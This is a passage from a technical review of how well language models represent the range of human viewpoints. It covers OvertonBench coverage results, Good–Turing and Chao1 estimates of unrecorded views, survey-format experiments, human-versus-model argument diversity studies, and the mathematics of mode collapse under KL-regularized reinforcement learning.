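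The threshold for coverage is an average rating of 4, meaning "mostly represented", among the people who hold a viewpoint. Poole-Dayan and colleagues define coverage in principle as a majority of those people feeling represented, but the average is sometimes a stricter test. If six people in a group of ten rate a response 5 and the other four rate it 1, most of the group feels fully represented, but the viewpoint counts as missing because the average is only 3.4.

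### How the models scored

The eight models' average scores of 0.35 to 0.41 are low, but well above the 0.169 that a model would get for representing just one group per question. Weighting each group by its size raises the models' average to 0.48, but only one model, DeepSeek V3, scored above the 0.524 that a model would get for representing only the largest group each time.

The gun-control question shows how low individual scores can be. OpenAI's o4-mini reflected two of the six viewpoints and scored 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted, as in the first section's example. The other seven models scored zero. Only three people, about 5% of participants, held the smaller of the two viewpoints.

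Poole-Dayan and colleagues also pooled the models, counting a viewpoint as covered if at least one of the eight covered it. The pooled score was 0.687, so none of the models represented the other 31% of viewpoints. A list built by collecting what several language models say could also leave out many viewpoints, but 31% isn't a direct estimate of how many. The share could be lower, because the models were answering a question and might have produced more viewpoints if asked for a list, and because a response can mention a view too briefly for its holders to feel represented. The share could also be higher, because a very small group's viewpoint can count as covered after one or two generous ratings, and pooling eight models gives it eight chances.

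On the 15 political questions, models with higher coverage tended to be those that people in the earlier slant study had rated as more politically slanted (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). o4-mini had the best coverage on these questions and was rated the second most slanted model in that study. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out minority views. This explanation is sensible, but the correlation is based on seven models and could easily be due to chance.

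The judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was off by 0.66 points on average when it predicted participants' ratings on the political questions. This was little better than averaging the participant's ratings of the other seven responses, which was off by 0.70. The correlation of 0.88 with the human ranking also needs careful reading, because it is the average of eight tests, each of which replaced one model's human ratings with predictions and kept the human ratings for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only 0.26 with the human ranking. Most of that drop is due to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranked first and people ranked seventh. Without it, the correlation is 0.68.

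Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge as a first filter, then human ratings for the models that pass, which seems about right. The judge's scores for newer models (0.35 for Grok 4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro) are rough indications at best. The judge makes scoring cheaper, but it works from the viewpoints that the survey found and doesn't add any to the list.

### What sixty people miss

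The 1,208 participants answered three questions each, so each question had about 60 participants. If a share $p$ of the population holds a view, the probability that a random sample of 60 includes nobody who holds it is $(1-p)^{60}$. A view may also need several holders before the clustering gives it its own group, so the table includes the probability that the sample has fewer than three.

| Share of the population | Nobody in the sample | Fewer than three people |
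|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 98% |
| 2% | 30% | 88% |
| 5% | 5% | 42% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 5% |

A list made this way is more likely than not to omit a view held by 1% of American adults, or more than two million people. A survey would need about 300 participants per question, five times as many as OvertonBench had, to have a 95% chance of including at least one person who holds it. These figures assume a random sample, but people who don't speak English or don't take paid online surveys had no chance of being selected, however common their views are.

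Whether a list includes a view held by only one participant depends on the minimum group size. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried minimums of one, three and five for each question and kept whichever grouping separated people best. With a minimum of three or five, one person can't form a group, so the list omits that person's view. With a minimum of one they can, and some of the published viewpoints do consist of a single participant. On universal basic income, for instance, three of the models covered one viewpoint out of six, and that viewpoint was held by one person, or 1.7% of the participants. A rare view is therefore listed or left out based on a statistical measure of separation, not on how well anyone could defend it.

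A larger American sample could still miss views held in other countries. Wu and Bodhwani surveyed 70 works on pluralism and related topics and found only four that tested Overton pluralism against an explicit human population. None of the four compared countries or looked at the range of views within particular subgroups. A view common in Indonesia or among American farmers could be missing from all of these lists without lowering any model's score.

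### Estimating how many views nobody recorded

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the species in a forest from a limited number of sightings. They can estimate roughly how many species they missed from the number they saw only once or twice. If they saw many species exactly once, there are probably others, about equally rare, that they happened to miss.

Suppose 60 people give their opinions on car-free streets, and a careful reader sorts these opinions into ten viewpoints held by 25, 14, 8, 5, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 people. Let $f_1$ be the number of viewpoints with one holder and $f_2$ the number with two. Here $f_1 = 4$ and $f_2 = 2$.

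The Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during their wartime codebreaking, gives the total share of the population whose views are missing from the sample:

$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{4}{60} \approx 0.07$$

This works because a sixty-first person should be about as likely to add a new viewpoint as the last of the 60 people would be if they spoke in random order. The last speaker adds a new viewpoint only if nobody else in the sample holds it, which is true of four people out of 60. So roughly 7% of the population holds some view that isn't on the list.

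Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the *number* of viewpoints, including those that nobody in the sample expressed:

$$\hat{S} = S_{\text{observed}} + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2} = 10 + \frac{16}{4} = 14$$

The formula comes from a simple model. Suppose there are $S$ equally common viewpoints, each with an average of $\lambda$ holders per sample. The expected numbers of viewpoints with zero, one and two holders are then approximately

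$$f_0 = S e^{-\lambda}, \qquad f_1 = S \lambda e^{-\lambda}, \qquad f_2 = \tfrac{1}{2} S \lambda^2 e^{-\lambda}$$

Squaring $f_1$ and dividing by $2f_2$ cancels the $\lambda$ terms and leaves $S e^{-\lambda}$, which is the number of unseen viewpoints. When some viewpoints are rarer than others, the true number is larger than this estimate, so Chao1 is best treated as a lower limit. In the example, at least four viewpoints are missing. A response that expresses seven of the ten listed viewpoints and none of the missing ones would have a measured coverage of 0.7 and a true coverage of at most 0.5.

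These estimates would be useful for reference sets if their assumptions held, but OvertonBench's question on gay conversion therapy shows how they can fail. Its 61 participants fell into 13 groups. Several models covered two groups that together contained 50 people (82%), so the other 11 people must each have been in a group of one. Good–Turing then implies that at least 18% of the population holds an unlisted view. A version of Chao1 for samples with few or no groups of two adds about 27 to 66 viewpoints, depending on how the 50 people were split between the two groups.

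Americans probably don't have 40 or more distinct viewpoints on conversion therapy. More likely, some of the 11 people held an ordinary view but voted in an unusual pattern on the few statements they saw. The estimators assume that every observation is in the right category, and they are very sensitive to mistakes in the rare categories because they rely almost entirely on those categories.

Even with perfect sorting, the number of viewpoints would depend on how finely the researcher divides opinion. Two beetles either belong to the same species or don't, but "keep access for shops" and "keep access for deliveries" could count as one viewpoint or two. Merging rare views into common ones lowers $f_1$ and makes a list look almost complete, while splitting views more finely does the reverse. Many people also hold several views at once, or a mixture.

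The estimators also assume that the observations are independent. OvertonBench mostly meets this assumption, since participants wrote their opinions before they saw anyone else's. Reddit comments are far from independent, because commenters read the thread first and may not repeat a point or defend an unpopular one. Lists like OP-V2 have no repeats to count, because each viewpoint appears once by design. A researcher could sample a language model many times and count the repeats, but this would estimate how many viewpoints the *model* can produce.

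Finally, both estimators cover only views that somebody in the sampled population already holds. They leave out defensible arguments that nobody has made yet, which are a large part of what a reward for novelty is supposed to find.

### Open and closed questions

Survey researchers usually test how a fixed list affects people's answers with a split-ballot experiment, in which similar groups get different versions of a question. In 1979, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published an experiment on what people most want in a job. One version offered five choices: high income, no danger of being fired, short working hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. The other let people answer in their own words. Salganik reports in *Wiki surveys* that nearly 60% of the open answers fell outside the five categories.

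Most readers would struggle to say what was wrong with the five choices, so the result is a good illustration of how a sensible list can fail. The 60% figure counts answers rather than distinct viewpoints, and two or three popular viewpoints missing from the list could account for most of those answers. Even a few such omissions would be a problem for a coverage reward.

A list can also draw people towards what is on it. Schuman and Jacqueline Scott showed this in 1987 with a question about the most important problem facing the country. Their closed version listed four problems that people seldom name: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion and pollution. Although respondents were told they could name a different problem, 60% chose one of the four, compared with about 2% who named one of them in the open version. We should therefore be cautious about human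 review of machine-written lists, because reviewers may find views acceptable that they would not have raised themselves.

In defense of lists, open questions miss views too. In another experiment, Schuman and Presser asked what children most need to learn to prepare them for life. When "to think for themselves" was on the list, 61.5% of respondents chose it, but only 4.6% mentioned it when they had to come up with an answer. Perhaps the list gave them the idea, but many may well have already valued independent thinking and taken it too much for granted to mention it.

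The wording of an open question also affects the answers. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, asked about 900 American adults one of four open questions, assigned at random. Among those asked for the most important problem facing the country today, 1% mentioned global warming or the environment. The share was 7% among those asked about the *world* today, and 14% among those asked about the world in the future. Among those asked for the most serious problem the world will face "if nothing is done to stop it", it was 25%, higher than for any other problem. These questions differ in meaning, so a person could answer them differently without contradiction. But a researcher who had asked only the first would have had little reason to put the environment on a list of Americans' concerns.

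A split-ballot experiment shows whether two versions of a question produce the same answers, but when the answers differ, it usually can't show which version is better. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, explain that answers about facts can sometimes be checked against outside records, while no such records exist for opinions.

Each format makes up for a weakness in the other, so someone building a reference set has a reason to use both. Open answers bring in views the researcher didn't think of, and a list then lets people recognize views they hold but didn't mention. OvertonBench does something like this by having participants write first and vote afterwards. A participant who had never thought of letting each street vote could still agree with the idea if one of the other sixty or so people had written it down.

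## Do today's models give a narrower range of views than people do?

Coverage and diversity rewards can only reinforce views that appear in the model's samples, so both depend on the range of views the model already gives. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on that range. It compares essays by people with essays by language models on the same contested questions.

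### One question, several writers

The human essays come from two publications that put a question to several invited writers. Kim and colleagues took 195 debates (1,039 essays, median length 352 words) from Room for Debate, a *New York Times* feature that ended in 2018, and 61 debates (448 essays, median length 1,150 words) from the forums of the *Boston Review*. They left out questions whose answers change quickly, because the models would have known about later events.

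Five models answered the same questions: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7. These were leading models in mid-2026, though newer ones have since come out. They wrote 23,381 essays under three conditions:

- **Default:** the model sees only the question and writes one essay at a time.
- **Varied:** the model writes as many essays as the debate had human writers, all in one go, with instructions to vary the claims and supporting arguments as widely as possible.
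- **Guided:** the model gets one human writer's main argument and tone, along with an anonymized biography, and writes as that person.

A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted one main argument and a set of supporting arguments from each essay. It then labeled pairs of arguments from the same debate "equivalent", "strong overlap", "weak overlap" or "different". Kim and colleagues count "equivalent" and "strong overlap" as a match. Two of them labeled 100 pairs by hand to check the judge. They agreed with each other on whether a pair matched 90% of the time (kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80), and each agreed with the judge 93% of the time. They agreed with the judge on the exact label only 69% and 63% of the time, but the main results don't depend on the exact label.

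The main measure is the unique rate, the share of arguments in a group that match no other argument in the group. Larger groups have more chances for a match, so Kim and colleagues work out the rate expected in random samples of equal size. If an argument matches $k$ of the other $n - 1$ arguments in its group, the chance that it has no match in a sample of $m$ arguments that includes it is

$$\binom{n-1-k}{m-1} \Big/ \binom{n-1}{m-1}$$

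The unique rate is this chance averaged over the whole group. In the default comparison, $m$ is at most five. Suppose two of nine writers make the same argument. A sample of five that includes the first also includes four of the other eight writers, so there is an even chance that it leaves out the second and the first counts as unique.

### What the models write by default

In the *Times* debates, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the *Boston Review* forums, the rates were 78.6% and 18.4%.

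The 3.4% figure leaves out any variety a model shows from one sample to the next, because Kim and colleagues reduced each model's default essays to a single representative. Five people who each asked a different model would probably see a little more variety than the figure suggests. Still, it shows that models from five companies have nearly the same typical answer to most of these questions.

In the *Times* debates, 77% of the models' default arguments matched at least one human argument. On questions with two clear sides, the models' essays took a strong position less often than the human essays did (63.4% versus 76.1%).

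A debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness is a good example. The table shows how many of the nine human writers and five models made each of several arguments:

| Main argument | People | Models, default | Models, varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the hygiene that prevents disease, but stop pursuing total sterility | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Teach and enforce hand washing better, because it saves lives | 1 | 0 | 4 |
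| Social change in the 19th century began the obsession, and advertising sustains it | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Ideas of hygiene differ between cultures, which causes misunderstandings | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Purification rituals are mainly a search for the sacred | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The obsession with sterility isolates people from one another | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Americans are not too clean, but they are careless in public places | 0 | 0 | 1 |

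All five models gave the same moderate answer by default. The answer is sensible, and two people also gave it, but someone who consulted all five models would not have learned about the other arguments.

The models may have been trained on many of these debates. Kim and colleagues therefore measured unique rates separately on six *Boston Review* forums published from May 2025 onwards, and found 84.0% for people and 35.6% for models. This check is limited because only Gemini's training data is known to end before all six appeared. But training on a debate should, if anything, help a model reproduce its range of arguments, so memorization is unlikely to explain the gap.

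### What they write when asked for variety

Telling the models to vary their essays had a large effect. The share of a model's main arguments that matched none of its other main arguments in the same debate was 45% for GPT, 53% for MiniMax, 58% for Claude, 63% for DeepSeek and 82% for Gemini. For all the human writers in a debate taken together, the same share was 62%.

More varied essays did not cover many more of the arguments people had made. Gemini's arguments were unique far more often than Claude's, but its essays recovered 55% of the distinct human arguments and Claude's recovered 50%, the highest and lowest figures among the five models. Gemini's extra variety came mostly from arguments that the human writers had not made. This is a problem for any diversity reward, since it would score Gemini's essays well above Claude's when their coverage is nearly equal.

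Pooling the varied essays from all five models raised recovery to 73.9% in the *Times* debates. The pool included 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8% of those made by one person, so nearly all of the missing arguments were one-offs. Even a list compiled from five leading models, each told to be as varied as possible, would therefore have left out about a quarter of the arguments in these debates. In the *Boston Review* forums, the pool recovered 63.1%.

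Adding more models widens the range of views less than adding more people does, because the models tend to have the same new ideas. In a debate about what is lost and gained as Silicon Valley shapes Washington, all five models, when told to vary their essays, argued that technology workers moving into government are a necessary corrective that improves public services. None of the human writers argued this. One human writer argued that the industry's lack of demographic diversity keeps it from serving everyone well, but none of the models did.

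A second group of people might not have recovered more than half of the human arguments either. Since 62% of the writers made an argument that nobody else in their debate made, only 38% shared an argument with another writer. A model that writes about as many essays recovers a larger share of the human arguments than that. This comparison favors the models, because editors presumably choose contributors who will disagree, and other people might repeat one another more. Still, the gap between people and models is much clearer in the default essays than in the varied ones.

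The high human rate also means that the debates are far from complete as reference sets. By the Good–Turing reasoning from the previous section, one more writer would have been more likely than not to add a new argument. In the *Times* debates, between 40% and 52% of each model's varied arguments matched no human argument, and another writer might have made some of these. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the unmatched arguments are defensible.

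### The same position for the same reasons

Two essays that reach the same conclusion for different reasons express different viewpoints. Kim and colleagues looked for this kind of variety in 16 *Times* debates where people and models shared a main argument. Among the human essays, 41.0% of the supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% for the models by default and 22.9% when they were asked for variety.

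When a model wrote as several different people in turn, guided each time by a human writer's position, an average of 18.4% of its supporting arguments were unique, less than half the human rate. Giving a model a persona therefore seems to change what it argues for more than the reasons it gives.

People also tended to give more specific reasons than the models did. For example, they cited Hurricane Sandy as evidence of inadequate flood protection or asked for bicycle lanes with a physical barrier. The models' answers more often cited unnamed research or recommended a general principle such as independence or continuity of care. A list-based reward might not detect this difference, because a short entry like "protect cyclists" would match both a general plea and a detailed proposal.

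### Comparison with a second group of people

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, include the human baseline that Kim and colleagues lack. They used creative tasks, not contested questions: thinking of uses for a rope, naming ten words as unrelated as possible, and writing short Harry Potter fan fiction. For each task, they split the human responses into two equal-sized groups and measured how much of one group the other covered, and how much of it the same number of model responses covered.

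To do this, they converted the responses to vectors and counted a human response as covered if another response lay within a set distance. That distance is generous, since half of the human responses have at least fifteen others in their own group that close. The models were five small open ones with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Average coverage was as follows, with temperature being a setting that makes sampling more random:

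| Source of responses | Uses for a rope | Unrelated words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, temperature 0.3 | 0.208 | 0.220 | 0.399 |
| Models, temperature 1.0 | 0.495 | 0.552 | 0.534 |
| Second group of people | 0.889 | 0.894 | 0.885 |

Nearly all of the models' responses (94% to 98%) were close to some human response, a higher share than in the second group of people, but they clustered around the most typical human responses. Coverage fell towards the edges of the human range for people too, but it fell more for the models. Each model added to the pool brought a smaller gain, and the pool still covered less than the second group of people, despite containing more responses.

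In the fan fiction, human passages that the models covered were more likely to name characters from the original books, while those they missed more often brought in outside characters or used sentence fragments. Some of this difference may be due to the assignment, since the people wrote for a fan site and the models answered a one-line prompt.

Yang and colleagues found a larger gap than the varied essays on public debates would suggest, but their models were much weaker. Their method also measures closeness in style and subject, not just in ideas. Of the rope uses that the method had counted as covered, human annotators and language models judged 77% clearly similar to the nearest model response. For events in the fan fiction, the figure was 32%.

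Book reviews are closer to opinions, and people write them without being invited to disagree. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) uses Goodreads reviews of 100 books as its human data. Majer and colleagues grouped the sentences about each book by topic, then sorted whole reviews into five types by their mix of topics.

The models covered individual topics well but covered the types, which are mixes of topics, poorly. Gemini 2.5 touched on 97.9% of the topics when it wrote as a series of different personas, but its reviews covered only 33.8% of the types. Across all models and prompts, coverage of the types ranged from 28.5% to 51.6%, compared with 97.6% for human reviews that the researchers had set aside. A model's reviews may mention almost everything that people mention but combine it in only one or two ways. This is indirect evidence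 about viewpoints, because two reviewers can discuss the same topics and reach opposite verdicts. Five types also give only a coarse picture of what readers think about a book.

### How similar are different models?

The best-known work on this subject is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). Jiang and colleagues collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, then used an embedding model to measure the similarity of the responses. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

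These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.2 as the similarity of random responses, but those responses answer different requests, and the current version of their paper acknowledges that this is not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) estimated a better baseline from pairs of responses that answer the same request with different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest average similarity between models. So a score of 0.71 doesn't show that two models gave the same idea.

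Some of the effect remains. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, and Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also relabeled 2,150 of the original responses to a request for a metaphor involving time, and 90.2% of them compared time to a river. Those responses are very concentrated, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has human responses to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but gave up because they suspected language models had written most of them.

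They also found that embedding scores can greatly exaggerate a gain in variety. Asking the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of how widely the responses spread, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be due to chance.

### Which stage of training narrows the output?

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by first training it to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then training it on people's preferences between answers. One way to do the second step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model that predicts people's preferences. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is an early and influential comparison of these stages. For each of 500 inputs,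 Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 outputs from models trained to summarize posts or follow instructions. The RLHF models' outputs were much less diverse than those of models trained only by imitation, although the RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar inputs.

Later researchers disagreed about which stage was to blame. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that imitation and reward-based training affect different kinds of diversity, and other work blamed one or the other depending on the task. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, could examine the question more closely because the developers of Olmo 3 had released the model at every stage. They compared three versions built on the same 7-billion-parameter base model. The table shows the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage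 of the base model's, averaged over 15 tasks:

| Version | Imitation | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Think lost most of its diversity when it learned to imitate the reasoning of just two other models. Instruct started from that imitation-trained model and regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity after learning from a wider range of sources. It then lost much of this again when trained on preferences. The result fits Kirk and colleagues' finding if preference training narrows a model mainly when it still has diversity to lose. It also suggests that training on broad example data can restore some of the lost diversity.

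RL-Zero skipped both earlier stages and kept nearly all of its diversity, so reinforcement learning doesn't always cause a collapse. But much of its training was on tasks like mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, so this result is weak evidence about what a reward for opinions would do.

On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics, Think lost 78% of its diversity. Its answers still often contradicted one another, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether it took different sides in similar language or was inconsistent.

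### Lost, or gathered into one answer?

Lake and colleagues have a more optimistic explanation for the loss of diversity. They argue that training removes poor answers and combines the useful content of many short answers into one long answer. If so, the viewpoints are still there, and someone who asks only once will see more of them than before the training.

Lake and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 2 gave both sides more often. They also checked whether its answers left out anything useful. For 50 open-ended questions, they compared each chat answer with five from the base model, and had GPT-4 rate how much of each base answer the chat answer covered and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with a lot of new content were mostly unhelpful, and some contained no proper answer.

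This explanation fits part of the newer evidence. The models' default answer on cleanliness combines a case for hygiene with a case against excess, as Lake and colleagues would expect. Kim and colleagues extract only one main argument from each essay, so an essay that fairly presents three positions still counts as having one. The 3.4% figure therefore can't show that the other positions are missing from the text.

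Gathering many views into each essay does not fully explain why the models' essays were more alike than people's. If the models were doing this, their supporting arguments should have been varied, but these were also far more repetitive than people's. In OvertonBench, which tests single responses directly, the models also missed most of the viewpoints. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues found that removing wrong answers accounted for about 62% of the lost diversity in one coding test but only 17% in a test of following instructions. The rest came from reduced variety among correct answers.

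The two sides also use different standards, since Lake and colleagues compare a trained model with its base model and Kim and colleagues compare models with people. If the base model seldom or never produced many of the views people hold, ordinary training could preserve all of its useful views and still leave those out. Lake and colleagues acknowledge this limit and tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters.

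There is also some reason to doubt GPT-4's judgment that the missing content was unhelpful. Kim and colleagues gave six automatic evaluators pairs of essays from the same debate, one with a common argument and one with a unique argument. All six favored the common argument more often than not, whether people or models had written the essays. The two reward models trained on general human preferences did so in 66% to 75% of debates. Common arguments may often be better, since several people thought of them independently. But if evaluators also favor arguments for being familiar, GPT-4 would have rated unusual content as less helpful than it was, and a model trained on such evaluators' ratings would learn to leave unusual content out.

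## Why does reinforcement learning settle on a few answers?

Evaluators that favor familiar arguments can narrow the range of answers a model gives, but reinforcement learning can also do this when the rewards are fair. Part of the explanation is mathematical. The objective that combines a reward with a KL penalty has an exact solution, so researchers can work out which policy the training aims for without running it. They agree on the solution but disagree about how much of the narrowing it explains.

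### The policy that training aims for

Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ under the starting model, $\pi(y)$ its probability under the policy, and $R(y)$ its reward. Training tries to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y) R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. Since $R(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{R(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

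$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominators don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities yet. Dividing each of them by their total, $Z$, gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The policy does not affect $Z$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Under $\pi^*$, each response's probability is its starting probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

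This result is older than the current dispute. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use it to compare two responses, $a$ and $b$. $Z$ cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \times \exp\left(\frac{R(a) - R(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the starting model always takes one side on car-free streets, arguing for expansion 90% of the time and for keeping current access 10% of the time. The best policy then depends on the rewards and on β:

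| Rewards | β | Expand | Keep access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | any | 90% | 10% |
| 0.3 higher for expanding | 0.1 | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| 0.3 higher for keeping access | 1 | 87% | 13% |
| 0.3 higher for keeping access | 0.1 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.3 higher for keeping access | 0.01 | almost 0% | almost 100% |

When the two positions earn equal rewards, odds of 9:1 stay at 9:1 for every value of β, so weakening the penalty would not change them, and neither would more training. Someone who asks once still has only a one-in-ten chance of reading the case for keeping access.

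When β is 0.1, a reward gap of 0.3, which is one step of OP-GRPO's coverage score, multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring response by $e^3$, or about 20. The multiplier grows quickly as β shrinks. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of a 0.1 gap with β at 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, and there the multiplier is more than $10^{43}$. At that setting, the model almost never produces a response that scores even slightly below the best one.

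The two positions become equally likely only when the rarer one's extra reward equals β times the logarithm of the starting odds against it, which here is 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this relationship in a simulation with two high-reward answers, one with a higher reward and the other more probable at the start. Under the formula, the preference should switch at a β of about 0.13, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

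Real training only approximates this formula, which is a good guide to which way training pushes the model but a poor one to the exact share each answer gets. Training usually stops well before the optimum, which may be one reason the RL-Zero version of Olmo 3 kept 93% of its base model's diversity. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also changes the effective size of a reward gap from prompt to prompt. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual way of coding GRPO's KL penalty gives a biased gradient, so the program doesn't optimize exactly the objective above.

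### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. Reverse KL, written KL(policy ‖ target), averages over the policy's responses, while forward KL, written KL(target ‖ policy), averages over the target's.

The difference matters when the policy can't copy the target. Take a target with two peaks: it argues for expansion 49.5% of the time, for keeping access 49.5% of the time, and for a vague compromise the remaining 1%. Suppose a very limited model has to choose between a one-sided policy and an even one:

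| | Expand | Compromise | Keep access | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| One-sided policy | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| Even policy | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.91 | 0.36 |

Reverse KL favors the one-sided policy. It heavily penalizes the even policy for offering the compromise a third of the time, when the target almost never does. The one-sided policy nearly always gives an answer that is common in the target, and reverse KL penalizes it little for missing the other peak. Forward KL penalizes that omission heavily, so it favors the even policy despite its vague compromises.

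Statisticians call reverse KL "mode-seeking" (a mode is a peak) and forward KL "mass-covering". But a model that could copy the target exactly would score zero on both measures, so the choice between them would not matter.

### Is reverse KL to blame?

The last form of the objective contains KL(π ‖ π\*), so training with the usual penalty does minimize a reverse KL. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the underlying reason the policy settles on a few answers. They say GRPO finds one high-reward response, reinforces it, and stops exploring others. They recommend approximating forward KL instead, which would push the policy to cover every good answer.

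GX-Chen and colleagues object that the usual intuition comes from simple models, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A language model can put probability on many separate answers, so it could match a two-peaked target under either measure. They think the problem is that the target itself has only one real peak at common settings. Either β is so small that tiny differences in reward become large differences in probability, or the rewards are equal and the target keeps the starting model's imbalance. The final version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (ICLR 2026) concludes that the objective induces collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used".

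They also worked out the best policy when the *penalty* uses forward KL. It has a different formula,

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}$$

where Λ is a constant larger than the highest reward. Two responses with equal rewards have the same denominator, so 9:1 still stays at 9:1. This shows that reversing the penalty would not help a rare answer. It doesn't refute Li and colleagues directly, because they want to minimize forward KL to a *target*, which is a different objective.

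Li and colleagues' own derivation, however, supports the view that the narrowing comes from the target distribution rather than from reverse KL. They treat standard methods as the limiting case with no bonus for randomness, where the target puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. Forward KL to that target would produce the same narrow policy as reverse KL.

Li and colleagues' experiments don't settle the matter either. They trained models on optimization puzzles, such as finding a short route through many cities, and compared each solution with one from a standard solver. On text puzzles, their method scored 43.9% and GRPO 40.1%. These scores measure the quality of the solutions but not how many different ones the model finds. Their policy also had lower entropy than the GRPO policy, meaning that its output was less random. They call this "structured diversity",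 which may be right, but a count of distinct solutions would have been more convincing. Their method also changes both the target and how it measures distance from that target, so either change could explain the improvement.

In a simpler experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model for a random number, either 1 or 2, and gave full reward for both. They used ordinary training with several values of β and several random seeds, and in all but one run the model ended up giving only one answer. In most runs that answer was 1, which the starting model already favored.

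This result clearly shows collapse, but the collapse is more extreme than the formula predicts. With equal rewards, the ratio of 1s to 2s should have stayed where it started. Unless the starting model hardly ever answered 2, something other than the target must have removed the second answer. The runs that didn't settle on 1 are even harder to explain with the formula.

### Chance, when the answers are equally good

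Without a KL penalty, a policy that always gives the same correct answer earns the same average reward as one that spreads its responses evenly over a hundred equally good answers. Chance variation in sampling can therefore determine which policy training produces.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* that these accidents tend to reduce variety. They modeled planning as finding a route through a network, with a reward of 1 for any valid route and 0 otherwise. Their theorem applies once the policy no longer takes wrong steps. From then on, whatever the policy's current state, its expected distance from an even spread over the valid next steps never falls.

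Reinforcement learning can settle on one answer even when two are correct and each starts at a probability of 50%. The policy samples one of them, receives the reward, and the update raises that answer's probability to, say, 51%. If it had sampled the other, the first would have dropped to 49%. The average of the two outcomes is still 50%, but either one leaves the probabilities less even than before. Later updates may restore the balance for a while, but the imbalance tends to grow. Once an answer is very rare, the policy seldom samples it, so training seldom reinforces it.

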